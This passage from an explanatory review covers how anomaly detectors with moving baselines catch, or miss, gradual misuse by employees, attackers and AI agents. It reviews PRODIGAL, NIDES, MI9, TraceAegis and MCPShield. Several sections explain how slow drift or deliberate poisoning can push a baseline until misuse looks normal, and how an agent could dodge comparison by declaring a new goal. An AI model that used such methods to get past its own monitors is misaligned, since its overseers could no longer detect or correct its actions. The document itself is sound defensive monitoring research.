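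1. The monitor sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts the answers into lists of numbers. Together these form the reference fingerprint.
2. Every few hours, it takes a new fingerprint and measures its distance from the reference.
3. It shuffles the answers between the two fingerprints many times. If few shuffles produce as large a distance as the real one, the difference is unlikely to be chance.
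4. It adds up the evidence from successive comparisons. When the total passes a limit, the monitor declares a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new reference.

Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on models they ran themselves, including a different model, a newer version and less precise arithmetic. The monitor detected almost all of them at the next fingerprint. The exception was lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints to detect.

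The temperature test shows why it helps to keep the reference fixed until enough evidence has accumulated. If the monitor had replaced the reference after every comparison, only one comparison would have compared the old setting with the new one, and the remaining 17 would have compared the new setting with itself. All the changes were sudden, though, so the tests do not show how well the monitor detects gradual ones.

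On commercial services in November 2025, the monitor raised an alarm at almost every fingerprint from one provider of the Kimi K2 model and none for the model's own developer. In December, another provider confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a switch to different hardware after a machine failed. Resetting the baseline after every alarm would keep an agent that uses the unstable provider in permanent warm-up, so a wider baseline or another provider would be more practical.

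### What deployment records can explain

If a company records every change to its agents, a detector can check whether a change in behaviour has an innocent cause. AWS recommends showing anomalies and deployments on the same dashboard. Hirschberg proposes checking three things:

- whether the change in behaviour coincides with a recorded change to the agent;
- whether the agent's other habits have stayed the same;
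- whether its use of processors, memory and the network remains within the usual range.

In one of his invented examples, a customer-support agent becomes 40% slower after a recorded model update but contacts the same services with the same credentials. He would treat this as expected. In another, a data-analysis agent starts using a new set of permissions two hours after someone revises its instructions. He would investigate this even though the timing fits, because new instructions do not normally require new permissions.

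The second example shows why matching dates is not enough. If a team changes an agent on two working days out of five, an unrelated attack has a 40% chance of falling on one of those days. If the team changes it daily, every attack coincides with a recorded change. The record has to specify what changed, and the detector needs information about which effects are plausible. An updated model can explain slower answers, and a new tool can explain contact with the service it uses.

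Staff records can serve the same purpose for people. A job transfer explains why an employee is opening new files, and a ticket for an urgent repair explains why an administrator is working at 3 a.m. But an approved change can itself be harmful, for instance if an attacker has tampered with an update. A matching record should therefore lower an alert's priority, but sensitive actions should still get a review.

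Slow changes often have no matching record because no single event starts them. An employee's workload may grow by a few files a week as a client expands, and the company will not log this. Most systems handle such changes by letting the baseline move.

### What a moving baseline absorbs

In the earlier example, a user with a normal average of 40 files and an sd of 10 reads half a file more every day. Now suppose the baseline updates each night with a half-life of 30 days, the sd stays fixed, and there is again no random variation.

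As calculated earlier, the gap between the user's count and this baseline levels off at 21.9 files, or about 2.2 sd. The baseline moves each night by 2.3% of the gap, so when the gap is 21.9 files, the baseline rises by half a file, as much as the user's count rises each day. A 3-sd alarm therefore never sounds, even if the user eventually reads thousands of files a day.

CUSUM still works, because the gap exceeds its daily allowance of 0.5 sd from day 12. It raises the alarm on day 28, four days later than with a fixed baseline. With a half-life of seven days, however, the baseline moves by 9.4% of the gap each night, so the gap stops growing at about 5.3 files, or 0.53 sd. The CUSUM total then rises by only 0.03 a day and doesn't trigger an alarm until day 204. By then the user reads 142 files a day, and even the crude fixed limit of 100 files would have triggered an alarm twelve weeks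 earlier.

The last column of the next table covers an honest employee who moves to a busier job and reads 50 files a day from the first day. All alarms come from CUSUM with the usual settings, k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Baseline | Largest gap during the slow rise | Alarm for the slow rise | Extra files by then | Alarm for the honest job change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No limit | Day 24 | 150 | Day 11 |
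| 30-day half-life | 2.2 sd | Day 28 | 203 | Day 14 |
| 14-day half-life | 1.0 sd | Day 36 | 333 | None |
| 7-day half-life | 0.53 sd | Day 204 | 10,455 | None |

A 14-day half-life catches the thief without raising an alarm for the job change, but this result depends on the numbers in the example. If the new job involves 60 files a day, CUSUM raises an alarm on day 5 even with a seven-day half-life. If the thief's count rises by only a tenth of a file a day, the gap between the count and a baseline with a 30-day half-life levels off at 0.44 sd. This is below CUSUM's allowance, so its total stays at zero even though the thief reads about 6,700 extra files in a year. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM would raise the alarm on day 82, after 340 extra files.

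Day-to-day variation in real counts helps the detector. With a 30-day half-life, the chance that at least one busy day has crossed the 3-sd limit reaches 50% around day 39, compared with day 31 for a fixed baseline. The same variation would probably make CUSUM with a seven-day half-life fire well before day 204. The ranking of the baselines in the table should stay the same, because a shorter half-life always leaves a smaller gap to detect.

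This makes the common advice to use short rolling windows risky. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous, which is true if normal behaviour keeps changing. It recommends weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. If a weekly baseline averages the past seven days, it trails the user in the example by only two files, or 0.2 standard deviations. On the same page, AWS promises detection of gradual shifts that never cross a fixed threshold, but a window this short would miss many of them.

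### Keeping an old reference

The most direct remedy is to store a frozen copy of the baseline and compare the moving baseline with it. Each night the moving baseline shifts by a fixed share of the gap, so its distance from the copy is proportional to the sum of all the gaps so far. Suppose a person reviews the account when the moving baseline is 10 files above the copy. This happens on day 49 with a 30-day half-life, and on day 30 with a seven-day half-life because the faster baseline follows the thief more closely. A rise of a tenth of a file a day, which CUSUM with the 30-day baseline misses entirely, reaches this limit on day 142.

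Legitimate changes in behaviour also make the frozen copy outdated, so someone has to replace it from time to time. If the company replaces it automatically every three months, a thief's current level of activity becomes part of the new reference. If a person must approve each replacement, the company has to pay for the reviews.

Comparing two moving baselines with different half-lives avoids having to replace a baseline on fixed dates. With half-lives of 7 and 90 days, the difference between them normally varies by about 2 files, so 6 files is a reasonable limit. The file-reading user exceeds it on day 24, as early as with CUSUM and a fixed baseline. The rise of a tenth of a file a day exceeds it around day 100. But after the legitimate move to 50 files a day, the difference stays above the limit for nearly eight weeks. The slower baseline also adapts eventually, so a sufficiently slow rise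 can go undetected.

### Limiting what enters the baseline

A cap limits how far the baseline can move in a day. If the baseline can rise by at most a tenth of a file a day, the gap in the original example keeps growing and reaches 3 standard deviations on day 74, which it would never do without a cap. The same cap makes the detector very slow to adapt to legitimate change. If an employee's new job involves 80 files a day, the baseline would take nearly a year to get within five files of that level. Caps therefore work best with a reset for changes the company has confirmed.

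Another option is to leave flagged data out of the update. This stops a burst of stolen files from becoming normal, but a slow rise can change the baseline before anything is flagged. By the time CUSUM fires on day 28, the baseline with a 30-day half-life has risen by 3.8 files. If the detector keeps nightly copies of the baseline, it can undo most of this rise by restoring the copy from day 11, when CUSUM's total was last at zero. That copy is only 0.7 files too high.

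Excluding flagged days from the baseline can also prevent the detector from ever learning new behaviour. If all of an employee's days in a new job are flagged, none of them enters the baseline, and the alarms continue until someone intervenes. Exclusion can also distort the sd. Suppose daily counts are normally distributed, and the detector leaves out every day more than 2 sd from the average and recalculates the sd from the rest. The sd shrinks by 12%, so the next round excludes more days and shrinks it further. The limit eventually settles at about 1.45 times the original sd, where it flags 15% of normal days instead of under 5%.

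When an agent uses an unfamiliar tool or file path, NabaOS raises an alert and automatically adds the item to the agent's list of known ones, so later uses raise no alert. This reduces repeated false alarms, but an attacker's tool also raises only one alert, and detecting it depends on someone reading that alert. Requiring a person to approve each item before it is added to the list would be safer but would require more attention.

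Robust statistics limit the influence of extreme days. Suppose a month has 29 ordinary days and one day with 400 files. That day raises the average from 40 to 52 and the standard deviation from 10 to about 65, so a limit set three standard deviations above the average rises from 70 files to almost 250. The median, which is the middle value when the days are sorted by size, and the median distance from it hardly move. A detector can multiply that median distance by 1.48 and use it in place of the standard deviation. Proofpoint, a security vendor, builds its user profiles from percentiles and a modified standard deviation, among other measures.

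Medians do not protect a baseline against gradual change, because they only limit the effect of outliers and a steady rise contains none. If a user's daily file count rises by half a file each day, the median and the average of the past 60 days both trail the current count by about 15 files.

Finally, a person can approve large changes to the baseline. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, compares prompts with stored examples of wanted and unwanted patterns. Users mark its alerts as right or wrong, and the monitor proposes a revised set of examples. An automatic check runs both sets on the same test before the revised set replaces the original. This guards against feedback that makes detection worse, but only if the test includes the relevant kind of misuse. The paper estimates that asking users only about borderline alerts would cut the labelling work by a factor of ten, but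 this estimate is theoretical and not based on a study of real users.

If every role change needs approval, a company with 2,000 staff who each change roles every two years would have about four reviews per working day, before counting changes to agents. SRI wanted to avoid such work, and one of Javitz and Valdes's criteria for a suitable statistical method was whether profiles could update without human intervention. A compromise is to accept small changes to a profile automatically and ask for approval only when the total change since the last approval passes a limit. The limit applies to the total because a limit on each change separately would miss a gradual rise.

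### Deliberate distortion

An attacker who knows that a baseline moves may try to move it on purpose, which is a form of poisoning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses how far an attacker can move the baseline of a simple detector. The detector represents normal behaviour by the average of past observations and flags anything too far from it. One of its update rules moves the average by a fixed fraction of the distance to each new observation, as the file-reading baseline does. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector and its current state but can only add new data.

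Earlier work had found encouraging results for a detector that keeps all its past observations. Each new observation counts for less as the history grows, so the amount of data an attacker needs increases exponentially with the distance they want to move the average. This also makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate change. Kloft and Laskov showed that when a detector keeps only a limited number of observations, the amount of data needed increases only in proportion to the distance. Without further protection, an attacker can therefore move the average as far as they like.

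They then analysed two restrictions that can put a strict upper limit on the attacker's gain. One caps the share of the data that the attacker controls. The other caps the rate of false alarms, which increase when the average moves away from everyone else's normal behaviour. Once the rate passes the cap, the operators can stop updating the average and restore an earlier copy. In tests on real web traffic and attacks, the calculated upper limits on the gain were close to what an attacker could achieve.

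These restrictions protect shared baselines much better than individual ones, because a person supplies all the data in their own profile, and it contains no one else's work against which a shift would stand out. An individual baseline therefore needs another safeguard, such as a frozen copy or a comparison with colleagues.

### MI9 and separate baselines for each goal

An agent may behave differently because it has a different task. In *MI9*, a framework for supervising agents as they run, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) from the model risk department at Barclays propose keeping a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals. If an agent that watches trading limits gradually sends fewer warnings, the detector can flag the decline by using the baseline for that goal. If the company has reassigned the agent to write reports, the detector uses another baseline.

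For each goal, MI9 stores how often the agent produces each type of event, which tools it uses and in what order. It compares recent activity with this record using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of shares are. In its usual form, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with nothing in common. If an agent's calls to two tools shift from a 70/30 split to 40/60, the divergence is 0.07. Like the shares in a NIDES profile, the divergence does not change if the agent does twice as much of everything. For quantities such as response times and resource use, MI9 uses the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones.

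An agent could avoid comparison with its past behaviour by declaring a new goal, whether because of an attack or an error in its reasoning. MI9 therefore adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside information support the declared change, and it keeps checking for goal manipulation in the meantime. If a goal has no history, MI9 uses the baseline of a similar goal where possible. Otherwise, it starts with cautious thresholds and a general anomaly detector, then refines the thresholds as data accumulate.

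MI9's design is less clear about how to handle an agent whose behaviour changes slowly while its goal stays the same. It uses sliding windows and thresholds that adapt to past variation. If a drifting agent's own data widen those thresholds, the detector could absorb the drift, just as the moving baseline absorbs the extra files. The paper does not specify a frozen reference or a limit on how far the thresholds can move.

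Wang and colleagues tested MI9 only as a whole, on 1,033 artificial scenarios. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the monitoring logs and calculated the scores. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing tools. The results provide no evidence that keeping a baseline for each goal works, because none of the listed attack types is gradual drift and the drift detector has no separate score. Wang and colleagues call for validation on live systems.

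## What tests on human users show

A convincing test of whether detectors catch gradual misuse would use records of real people's activity that contain misuse carried out in small steps over weeks or months. It would run a detector with long memory and a stateless or short-window detector on the same records, with both set to raise the same number of false alarms. It would also report how long each took to raise an alarm, because a case can count as "detected" long after most of the damage is done.

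In a test, the length of the cases matters as much as the length of the detector's memory. If every case begins and ends within a month, the test cannot show whether a detector with six months of history would catch a slower one.

### NIDES and NADIR

Early researchers mostly studied whether a computer could tell its users apart. Anderson, Frivold and Valdes (1995), in *Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)*, credit studies at SRI and the company Sytek with the first experimental evidence that it could. The studies also found habits that distinguished normal behaviour from several kinds of simulated intrusion. SRI's tests of NIDES likewise compared users with each other, by replaying one user's records through another's profile, so they measured detection of impersonation rather than of slow change in a user's behaviour.

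The Safeguard project, which concerned exported computers on which buyers could run only approved applications, applied this test to programs. SRI gave each application its own profile and checked whether NIDES would notice a different program in its place. Some of the impostors were special programs that needed a lot of computing power, and others were ordinary applications that SRI compared with another application's profile. NIDES caught the impostor in 101 of 130 cases (78%), with a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. This is respectable for impersonation, but NIDES missed the other 22% even though the whole program had been replaced. None of the impostors was a program whose own behaviour had gradually changed.

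NADIR, a system at Los Alamos National Laboratory, summarised each user's activity in a weekly profile and compared it with rules that security experts had written. Weekly totals can reveal a slow rise quite early if the limit is set for the individual user. The file-reading user from the earlier examples normally reads 280 files in a seven-day week, with an sd of about 26. The weekly total passes a limit of 3 sd above normal in week 4, only a few days after CUSUM, the running total of deviations, would raise an alarm. A single limit for all staff must also allow for differences between colleagues. With the earlier figure of 15 files a day for those differences, the same user stays below a 3-sd limit until week 14.

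### PRODIGAL: invented thefts in real records

The most realistic tests of insider-threat detection used records from a real company. The US defence research agency DARPA collected monitoring data from an unnamed business with about 5,500 staff for its ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales) programme. Software on the employees' computers logged roughly 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, file accesses, emails, print jobs and web visits. An independent team led by CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote fictional cases of misuse based on real ones, then added matching log entries to the records of employees whose normal work suited each case.

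*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes how PRODIGAL, a system built by the contractor SAIC and four universities, searched for these cases. CERT's team altered the records of 13 users in September 2012 and six in October, the first two test months. About 0.08% of user-days (one person's activity on one day) contained added entries. In the main scenario, three colleagues steal company documents to start a competing firm. In another, users try to get around the monitoring software. The developers learned which records had been altered only after they had produced their results.

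One of the best detectors, RPAD, needs no examples of misuse. It takes a sample of real user-days, each covering one user's activity on one day, and creates an equal number of fake ones by drawing each measure separately. A fake day might therefore combine one person's printing with another's file copying. RPAD then learns to tell real days from fake ones, and it treats a real day as suspicious if its combination of measures resembles the fakes.

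Senator and colleagues ran RPAD on several versions of the data. In one, they ranked each day's values against the same user's other days. In another, they ranked them against all users' values on the same day, and in a third they used the raw counts. The table compares the results with those of a detector designed to find the leader of a group of thieves. The September data contained 98 malicious user-days.

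| Detector | AUC | Malicious days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAD, same user's days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| RPAD, all users on the same day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| RPAD, raw counts | 0.879 | 0 | 10 | 56 |
| Leader of a group theft | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious day gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. In a month of about 130,000 user-days, the detector's AUC of 0.970 means that a malicious day ranks below about 3,900 innocent ones on average. Investigators with time to check only the top 500 days would have found three malicious days with this detector and 43 with the one designed for group theft, which had the lowest AUC of the four.

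Investigators need only one suspicious day per culprit, so missing most of the malicious days may not matter. In October, comparison with the user's own days reached an AUC of 0.979, and two malicious days ranked in the top 50. These days came from separate groups of thieves, so following up on both could have exposed both groups.

Of the three forms of comparison, Senator and colleagues found that comparison with the user's own days gave the best results. This supports individual baselines, but the evidence is weaker than it looks:

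- The raw-count version is the nearest thing in the study to a stateless detector, since it holds no information about the individual. It also used a different type of classifier and a different method of creating fake days, so the user's history may not explain the whole difference in AUC.
- The history was short. The ranking covers the user's days in the period under analysis, apparently a single month, and it includes days after the one in question. A live detector would not have those later days.
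- Ranks discard size. A user's busiest day gets the top rank whether it has 41 files or 400, and every honest employee also has a busiest day.

Combining measures is important because a thief's most active days for file copying, removable drive use and late logins may coincide, whereas an honest employee's may not. When Senator and colleagues removed the 29 measures that varied least across all user-days, the AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793, so measures that look useless individually evidently contributed a lot together.

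PRODIGAL could also have compared behaviour over longer periods. Its designers created a visual language for describing searches, and one of their examples looks for users whose past month differs from the previous six months. They report no result for such a search.

### Eight months of cases, each a month long

In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues extended the tests to eight months, from September 2012 to April 2013. CERT's team inserted 27 cases based on 13 stories. No case lasted longer than a month, and the researchers treated each month as an independent experiment, so the longer period gave them more cases without adding slower ones.

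Young and colleagues also combined several detectors into an ensemble, because nobody knows in advance which one will work best. They pooled the 1% of user-days that each detector ranked most unusual to form a rough consensus. They started with the detector that agreed most with this consensus, then added detectors that differed as much as possible from those already chosen, provided that agreement with the consensus did not fall.

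| Month | Best single detector compares each day with | Its AUC | Ensemble AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Same user's days | 0.970 | 0.882 |
| October 2012 | Same user's days | 0.980 | 0.888 |
| November 2012 | All user-days, raw counts | 0.747 | 0.721 |
| December 2012 | The rest of the company | 0.868 | 0.840 |
| January 2013 | All user-days, raw counts | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| February 2013 | The rest of the company | 0.779 | 0.764 |
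| March 2013 | The rest of the company | 0.890 | 0.873 |
| April 2013 | All user-days, raw counts | 0.886 | 0.886 |

Comparing users with themselves produced the best detector in the first two months, but in the other six the best one used raw counts or a comparison with the whole company. A change in the type of misuse may explain this. The start-up thefts of September and October involved bursts of file copying, which stand out against a person's other days. Later cases included hidden encryption, sabotage before a layoff and the sale of login details. A baseline of several months might have done better than one of a few weeks, but nobody tested this.

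Young and colleagues state that the ensemble came within 5% of the best individual detector. This holds for six of the eight months and for the average, but the gap was about 9% in September and October. In January and April, the ensemble's AUC matches one of its eight members' to four decimal places, which would be unlikely for an average of eight detectors. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) repeats the 5% claim for a 16-month run.

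The ensemble also had a higher AUC than the detectors designed for particular stories, by about 40% in two of the months. This comparison can mislead, as the September table shows. A specialised detector ignores most user-days, which lowers its AUC, but it may place more malicious days at the very top of the list.

In one success that Young and colleagues describe, the two start-up thefts in October each added only about 500 log entries, or roughly half a percent of the thieves' activity that month. The best detector still ranked one group's most suspicious day 13th and the other's 17th among about 150,000 user-days. A surge in file activity over five consecutive days exposed the thieves. PRODIGAL can therefore find a very small amount of misuse in a large body of real data if the misuse is concentrated in time.

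Slow misuse is harder to detect. Young and colleagues warn that insiders who adopt malicious habits gradually can create a baseline that looks normal, which reduces their chance of detection. The experiments did not measure the size of this reduction. The detectors also received each month's records as a batch, and the results do not include how long detection took.

### Synthetic employees and random splits

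Few companies let outsiders study their employees' records, so many researchers use synthetic data. CERT publishes the best-known collection, which simulates the logins, emails, web visits and file copying of staff at an invented company. One of its scenarios involves gradual change, with an employee searching a colleague's computer for interesting files more and more often over several months.

*Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor et al., 2017) tested a recurrent neural network on this collection. The network keeps a list of numbers for each user, called its state, and updates the list after each day's activity. It uses the state to predict the user's next day, and a day that differs greatly from the prediction gets a high anomaly score. Unlike the frequencies in a NIDES profile, the state can preserve information about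 the order of events.

A detector that predicts behaviour accurately can miss gradual misuse. If a user who normally reads 40 files a day has read 54, 54.5 and 55 on the last three days, a network that has learned the trend will predict 55.5 for the next. The prediction is right, so the anomaly score is low. Even a network that predicts the previous day's value would be only half a file off. To catch the rise, the detector would have to compare the user's state with an old copy of it, or add up the errors from a model that does not learn the trend.

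Synthetic data can also make false alarms look rarer than they are. If a program generates each day's file count independently, with a standard deviation of 10 files, the 30-day average has a standard deviation of only 1.8 files. A detector can then raise an alarm at 5.5 files above normal and falsely flag an honest user in about 0.13% of months. Real workloads also rise and fall from month to month. If these changes have a standard deviation of 5 files, an honest user exceeds the same limit in 15% of months. Realistic synthetic data would have to include new projects, holidays and job changes, and few people know how common these are in a typical company.

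How researchers split data into training and test sets can distort scores further. They often train a classifier on some of the days labelled innocent or malicious, then test it on the rest. Suppose the data contain the file-reading user's first 60 days, all labelled malicious, and a researcher assigns 70% of all days at random to training. If day 30, with 55 files, is in the test data, there is a 91% chance that day 29 or day 31 is in the training data. Those days have nearly the same count and the same label, so a classifier that has only memorised this thief's days can score very well and still fail to recognise other thieves.

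Randomly splitting the days has a different effect on a detector that learns a baseline without labels. If 70% of the same 60 days go into the user's baseline, the baseline is about 55 files instead of 40. The 70 files of day 60 are then 1.5 standard deviations above it, half the true deviation. In both cases, the detector learns from days that come after the days it is evaluating.

A fair test trains the detector on earlier months and evaluates it on later ones. It also keeps each case, and any copies of the same scenario under other users' names, entirely in either the training data or the test data. For gradual misuse, the results should include the day of the first alarm for every case, because a high share of correctly classified days may only mean that the detector recognises the last, busiest days of each theft.

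### A laboratory test from 2026

*From Noise to Signal* compared fixed rules, a learned baseline and language models on the same login behaviour. The researchers set up a monitored computer and a second one to attack it from, and produced 75 scenarios of normal, borderline and clearly anomalous activity. Wazuh, an open-source security product, applied its predefined rules. OpenSearch, a search and analysis system, used a statistical detector that learns the usual pattern in a stream of measurements. Three language models received a description of each scenario and rated its severity on a six-point scale.

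The published percentages imply that 51 of the 75 scenarios were anomalous and 24 normal:

| Detector | Anomalies found, of 51 | False alarms, of 24 | Borderline anomalies found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch, learned baseline | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Wazuh, fixed rules | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language model | 45 | 2 | 16 |

The learned baseline did no better than the fixed rules on borderline cases, but they differed by only one scenario, which is too little to rank them. Both were extremely conservative in flagging anomalies. A program that called every scenario anomalous would have been right 68% of the time, compared with 52% for Wazuh and 49% for OpenSearch. The two products might have found more anomalies at a more sensitive setting, so the comparison would be fairer at equal false-alarm rates.

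The language model also had an easier task than Wazuh and OpenSearch. Its instructions drew attention to seven behavioural cues, and it received each scenario as a whole, while the other two had to work from the stream of log data. A person or program must collect the relevant events before a model can assess them, and this may be the hardest part when misuse is spread over months. The result suggests that language models could help judge events that a detector has already gathered, but it does not show that they can replace the memory needed to gather them.

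The results depended on the choice of model. Of the other two models, Qwen 2.5 7B found 11 of the 20 borderline anomalies. GPT-OSS 20B recognised all five for which it answered in the required format, but its other 15 answers were unusable.

### How long real misuse lasts

According to Young and colleagues, CERT found that two-thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month, which was one reason to limit PRODIGAL's cases to that length. That still leaves a third that take a month or longer. The true share of slow cases is probably higher, because misuse that never attracts attention is not recorded.

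A 2012 study by the Software Engineering Institute, CERT's parent organisation, examined fraud in US financial firms. It concluded that insiders who worked "low and slow" did more damage and escaped detection for longer. This supports the case for detecting gradual misuse, but the researchers used the histories of solved cases and did not run a detector on the firms' old logs. The study therefore can't show whether a behavioural profile would have exposed the fraud earlier.

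### Slow password guessing at Berkeley Lab

The study that comes closest to a full test concerns outside attackers rather than insiders. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) analysed logins at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory from 2005 to 2012. SSH is a widely used program for logging in to a remote computer, and attackers constantly try to guess SSH passwords. Some spread their guesses over hundreds or thousands of hijacked computers, so that each makes only a few attempts and looks like a user who has forgotten a password.

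Javed and Paxson therefore built a baseline for the whole laboratory. They divided all password logins into batches of 100 and counted the failures in each. Without an attack, a batch contained 7 failures on average, with an sd of 4.24. Their detector uses CUSUM:

new total = max(0, old total + failures in the batch − 7 − 5)

Here 7 is the normal average and 5 is the allowance. An ordinary batch reduces the total by 5 on average. If attackers add 10 failures to every batch, the total rises by an average of 5 per batch. The detector raises an alarm at a total of 20, which should take about five batches. The laboratory had about 500 password logins a day, so the alarm should come after about one day and 50 guesses.

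Synthetic data can understate how much login failures vary between batches. If every login had the same 7% chance of failure, independently of the others, the standard deviation in these batches would be only 2.55. The real figure is two-thirds higher because some people fail more often than others, and someone who has forgotten a password tends to fail repeatedly. Javed and Paxson used a distribution that allows for this extra variation.

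Even so, their forecast of false alarms was too low. They calculated one per 3,720 batches, which at five batches a day is one every two years, or about four over the eight years. They mistakenly equate this rate with two a year, or 16 in total. When they ran the detector on records from which they had removed attackers and automated logins, it raised 12 false alarms, which is still a very manageable number. One likely reason for the low forecast is that the calculation assumes successive batches are independent and have a constant average, but the laboratory's typical failure rate changed from year to year.

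On the full records, the detector reported 99 periods of coordinated attack, nine of which were false alarms. Javed and Paxson grouped the other 90 into 35 campaigns. Attackers broke in during two of these campaigns, and the laboratory had apparently missed one of the break-ins. The total number of attacks is unknown, so nobody can calculate what share the detector missed. Javed and Paxson also relied partly on manual analysis to decide which computers had acted together.

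Javed and Paxson report that a detector with a limit for each attacking computer would have missed every campaign. This follows from their method, because they had first removed any computer that failed at least 20 times on one server within an hour without a successful login. They acknowledge that a stronger detector, which counts each computer's attempts across the entire site every hour, could have caught a large share of the campaigns. They name three that it would have missed and mark a fourth as stealthy in their results table.

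One of those three campaigns lasted about six weeks in late 2008, when 1,097 computers attacked 22 of the laboratory's machines, and some activity returned the following April. In autumn 2009, another 1,734 computers attacked five machines over roughly a month, each making between five and six attempts per hour of activity. The third campaign lasted only three days but was clearly aimed at the laboratory, since all six usernames the attackers tried existed there.

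The study covers real attacks that lasted for weeks, compares its method with ones that look at shorter periods, and counts false alarms. It calculates the detection delay for an attack of a chosen size but does not report the measured delay for each campaign. Its baseline describes an organisation, so the results do not apply directly to profiles of individuals.

The campaigns were also slow in a different way from the file-reading user. Each computer made few guesses, but together they raised the laboratory's failure rate sharply, and about a day's combined evidence was enough to detect them. The detector succeeded mainly because it combined evidence from many computers. When a dishonest employee works alone, there are no other sources to combine, so the evidence has to come from many days of that person's activity.

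At Berkeley Lab, a long record of logins also helped separate attackers from staff who had mistyped their passwords. Once the detector had found a possible attack, Javed and Paxson excluded every combination of computer and username that had ever logged in successfully. On days with an attack, this removed about 100 legitimate combinations on average. Over the eight years, they wrongly classified only 37 harmless computers as attackers, compared with 9,306 they identified as taking part in attacks.

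## What tests on AI agents and AI services show

A detector for AI agents may flag a single abnormal run, for example because the agent used its tools in a strange order. It may instead flag a change in an agent's behaviour over many runs, or a customer of an AI service who spreads misuse over many requests that look harmless one by one.

A purchasing agent can illustrate all three. If it submits an order before finding out which department is responsible, that run is abnormal. If it gradually sends more orders to one supplier, each run may look normal while the overall pattern changes. If an employee has it split one large order into ten small ones to avoid the stricter procedure for large orders, the evasion is visible only when the ten requests are viewed together. A detector that works well for one of these cases may be useless for the others.

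### Abnormal runs

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, present a detector that judges one run at a time. It uses the log of an agent's tool calls, including what each tool received and returned, but not the agent's instructions or reasoning. It builds a profile from normal runs and applies it as follows:

1. It arranges the tools in levels according to the order in which normal runs use them. Tools that appear in either order share a level.
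2. It splits each run into short sequences with one tool from each level. For example, a hospital agent may look up a patient's symptoms, ask for a recommendation, and then fetch checklists from orthopaedics and psychiatry. This run becomes two sequences, one for each department.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs, such as knee pain or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics.
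4. When a new run arrives, the detector checks whether its sequences have occurred before. If they have, a language model checks whether the conditions fit. The detector flags the run if either check fails.

The profile preserves the order of events, which NIDES discards, but it contains no frequencies or dates. Once a sequence has entered the profile, later data cannot remove it, so misbehaviour in the training runs would permanently count as normal.

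Liu and colleagues tested the detector on two of their own agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. Each agent produced 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs used a new sequence of tools, and the other half used a familiar sequence that was wrong for the case, such as one that referred a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

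For comparison, the same language models also judged the runs without a profile. The published rates imply that each test used all 300 abnormal runs and about 300 normal ones, which gives these counts for the two strongest models:

| Agent and language model | Abnormal runs found without profile | With profile | False alarms without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 233 | 289 | 15 | 10 |
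| Hospital, GPT-OSS-120B | 233 | 291 | 6 | 23 |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 227 | 280 | 12 | 21 |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 147 | 280 | 7 | 18 |

A profile of normal runs improved detection, most of all for purchase requests that went to the wrong department by a familiar route. GPT-OSS-120B found 13 of these 150 runs without the profile and 130 with it. This is probably because general knowledge is enough to recognise that back pain does not belong in psychiatry, but not to identify which division of a particular company buys supplier audits.

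The profile also increased false alarms in three of the four comparisons. With it, the detector flagged between 3% and 8% of normal runs. For an agent with 500 runs a day, that would mean roughly 17 to 38 false alarms.

Splitting runs into short sequences was essential. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, GPT-OSS-120B classified only 42% of the hospital runs correctly, worse than a coin toss. Without the summarised conditions, it still classified 89% correctly.

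Another test used an agent that looks for security flaws at a technology company. The company's testers tampered with the order of the agent's steps or with the code it ran, and TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such runs. This is better evidence than the simulated hospital test because the agent was in real use, but Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for it, so TraceAegis may have scored well by flagging many normal runs too.

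All of these agents follow a largely fixed procedure. TraceAegis would have trouble with an agent that backtracks after an error, because it assigns tools to levels by position. According to the published algorithm, if a single normal run returns to its first tool at the end, every tool in that run moves to the same level, and the profile then accepts those tools in any order. A general office assistant may take a different route each time, so its profile would probably have very little order to enforce.

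TraceAegis also doesn't count runs. If an employee splits a large order into ten small ones, each run has a familiar sequence and suitable conditions, so the detector would pass all ten.

### Changes over many runs

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares behaviour across calls, but it profiles the agent's tools rather than the agent itself. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Outside companies run many of the servers that provide these tools, and a server can behave well until customers trust it and then start doing something else.

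MCPShield has three stages. Before an agent uses a server, MCPShield sends the server test requests with invented data. During each real call, it runs the server in an isolated environment and records which files and network addresses the server uses. After several calls, it compares the server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

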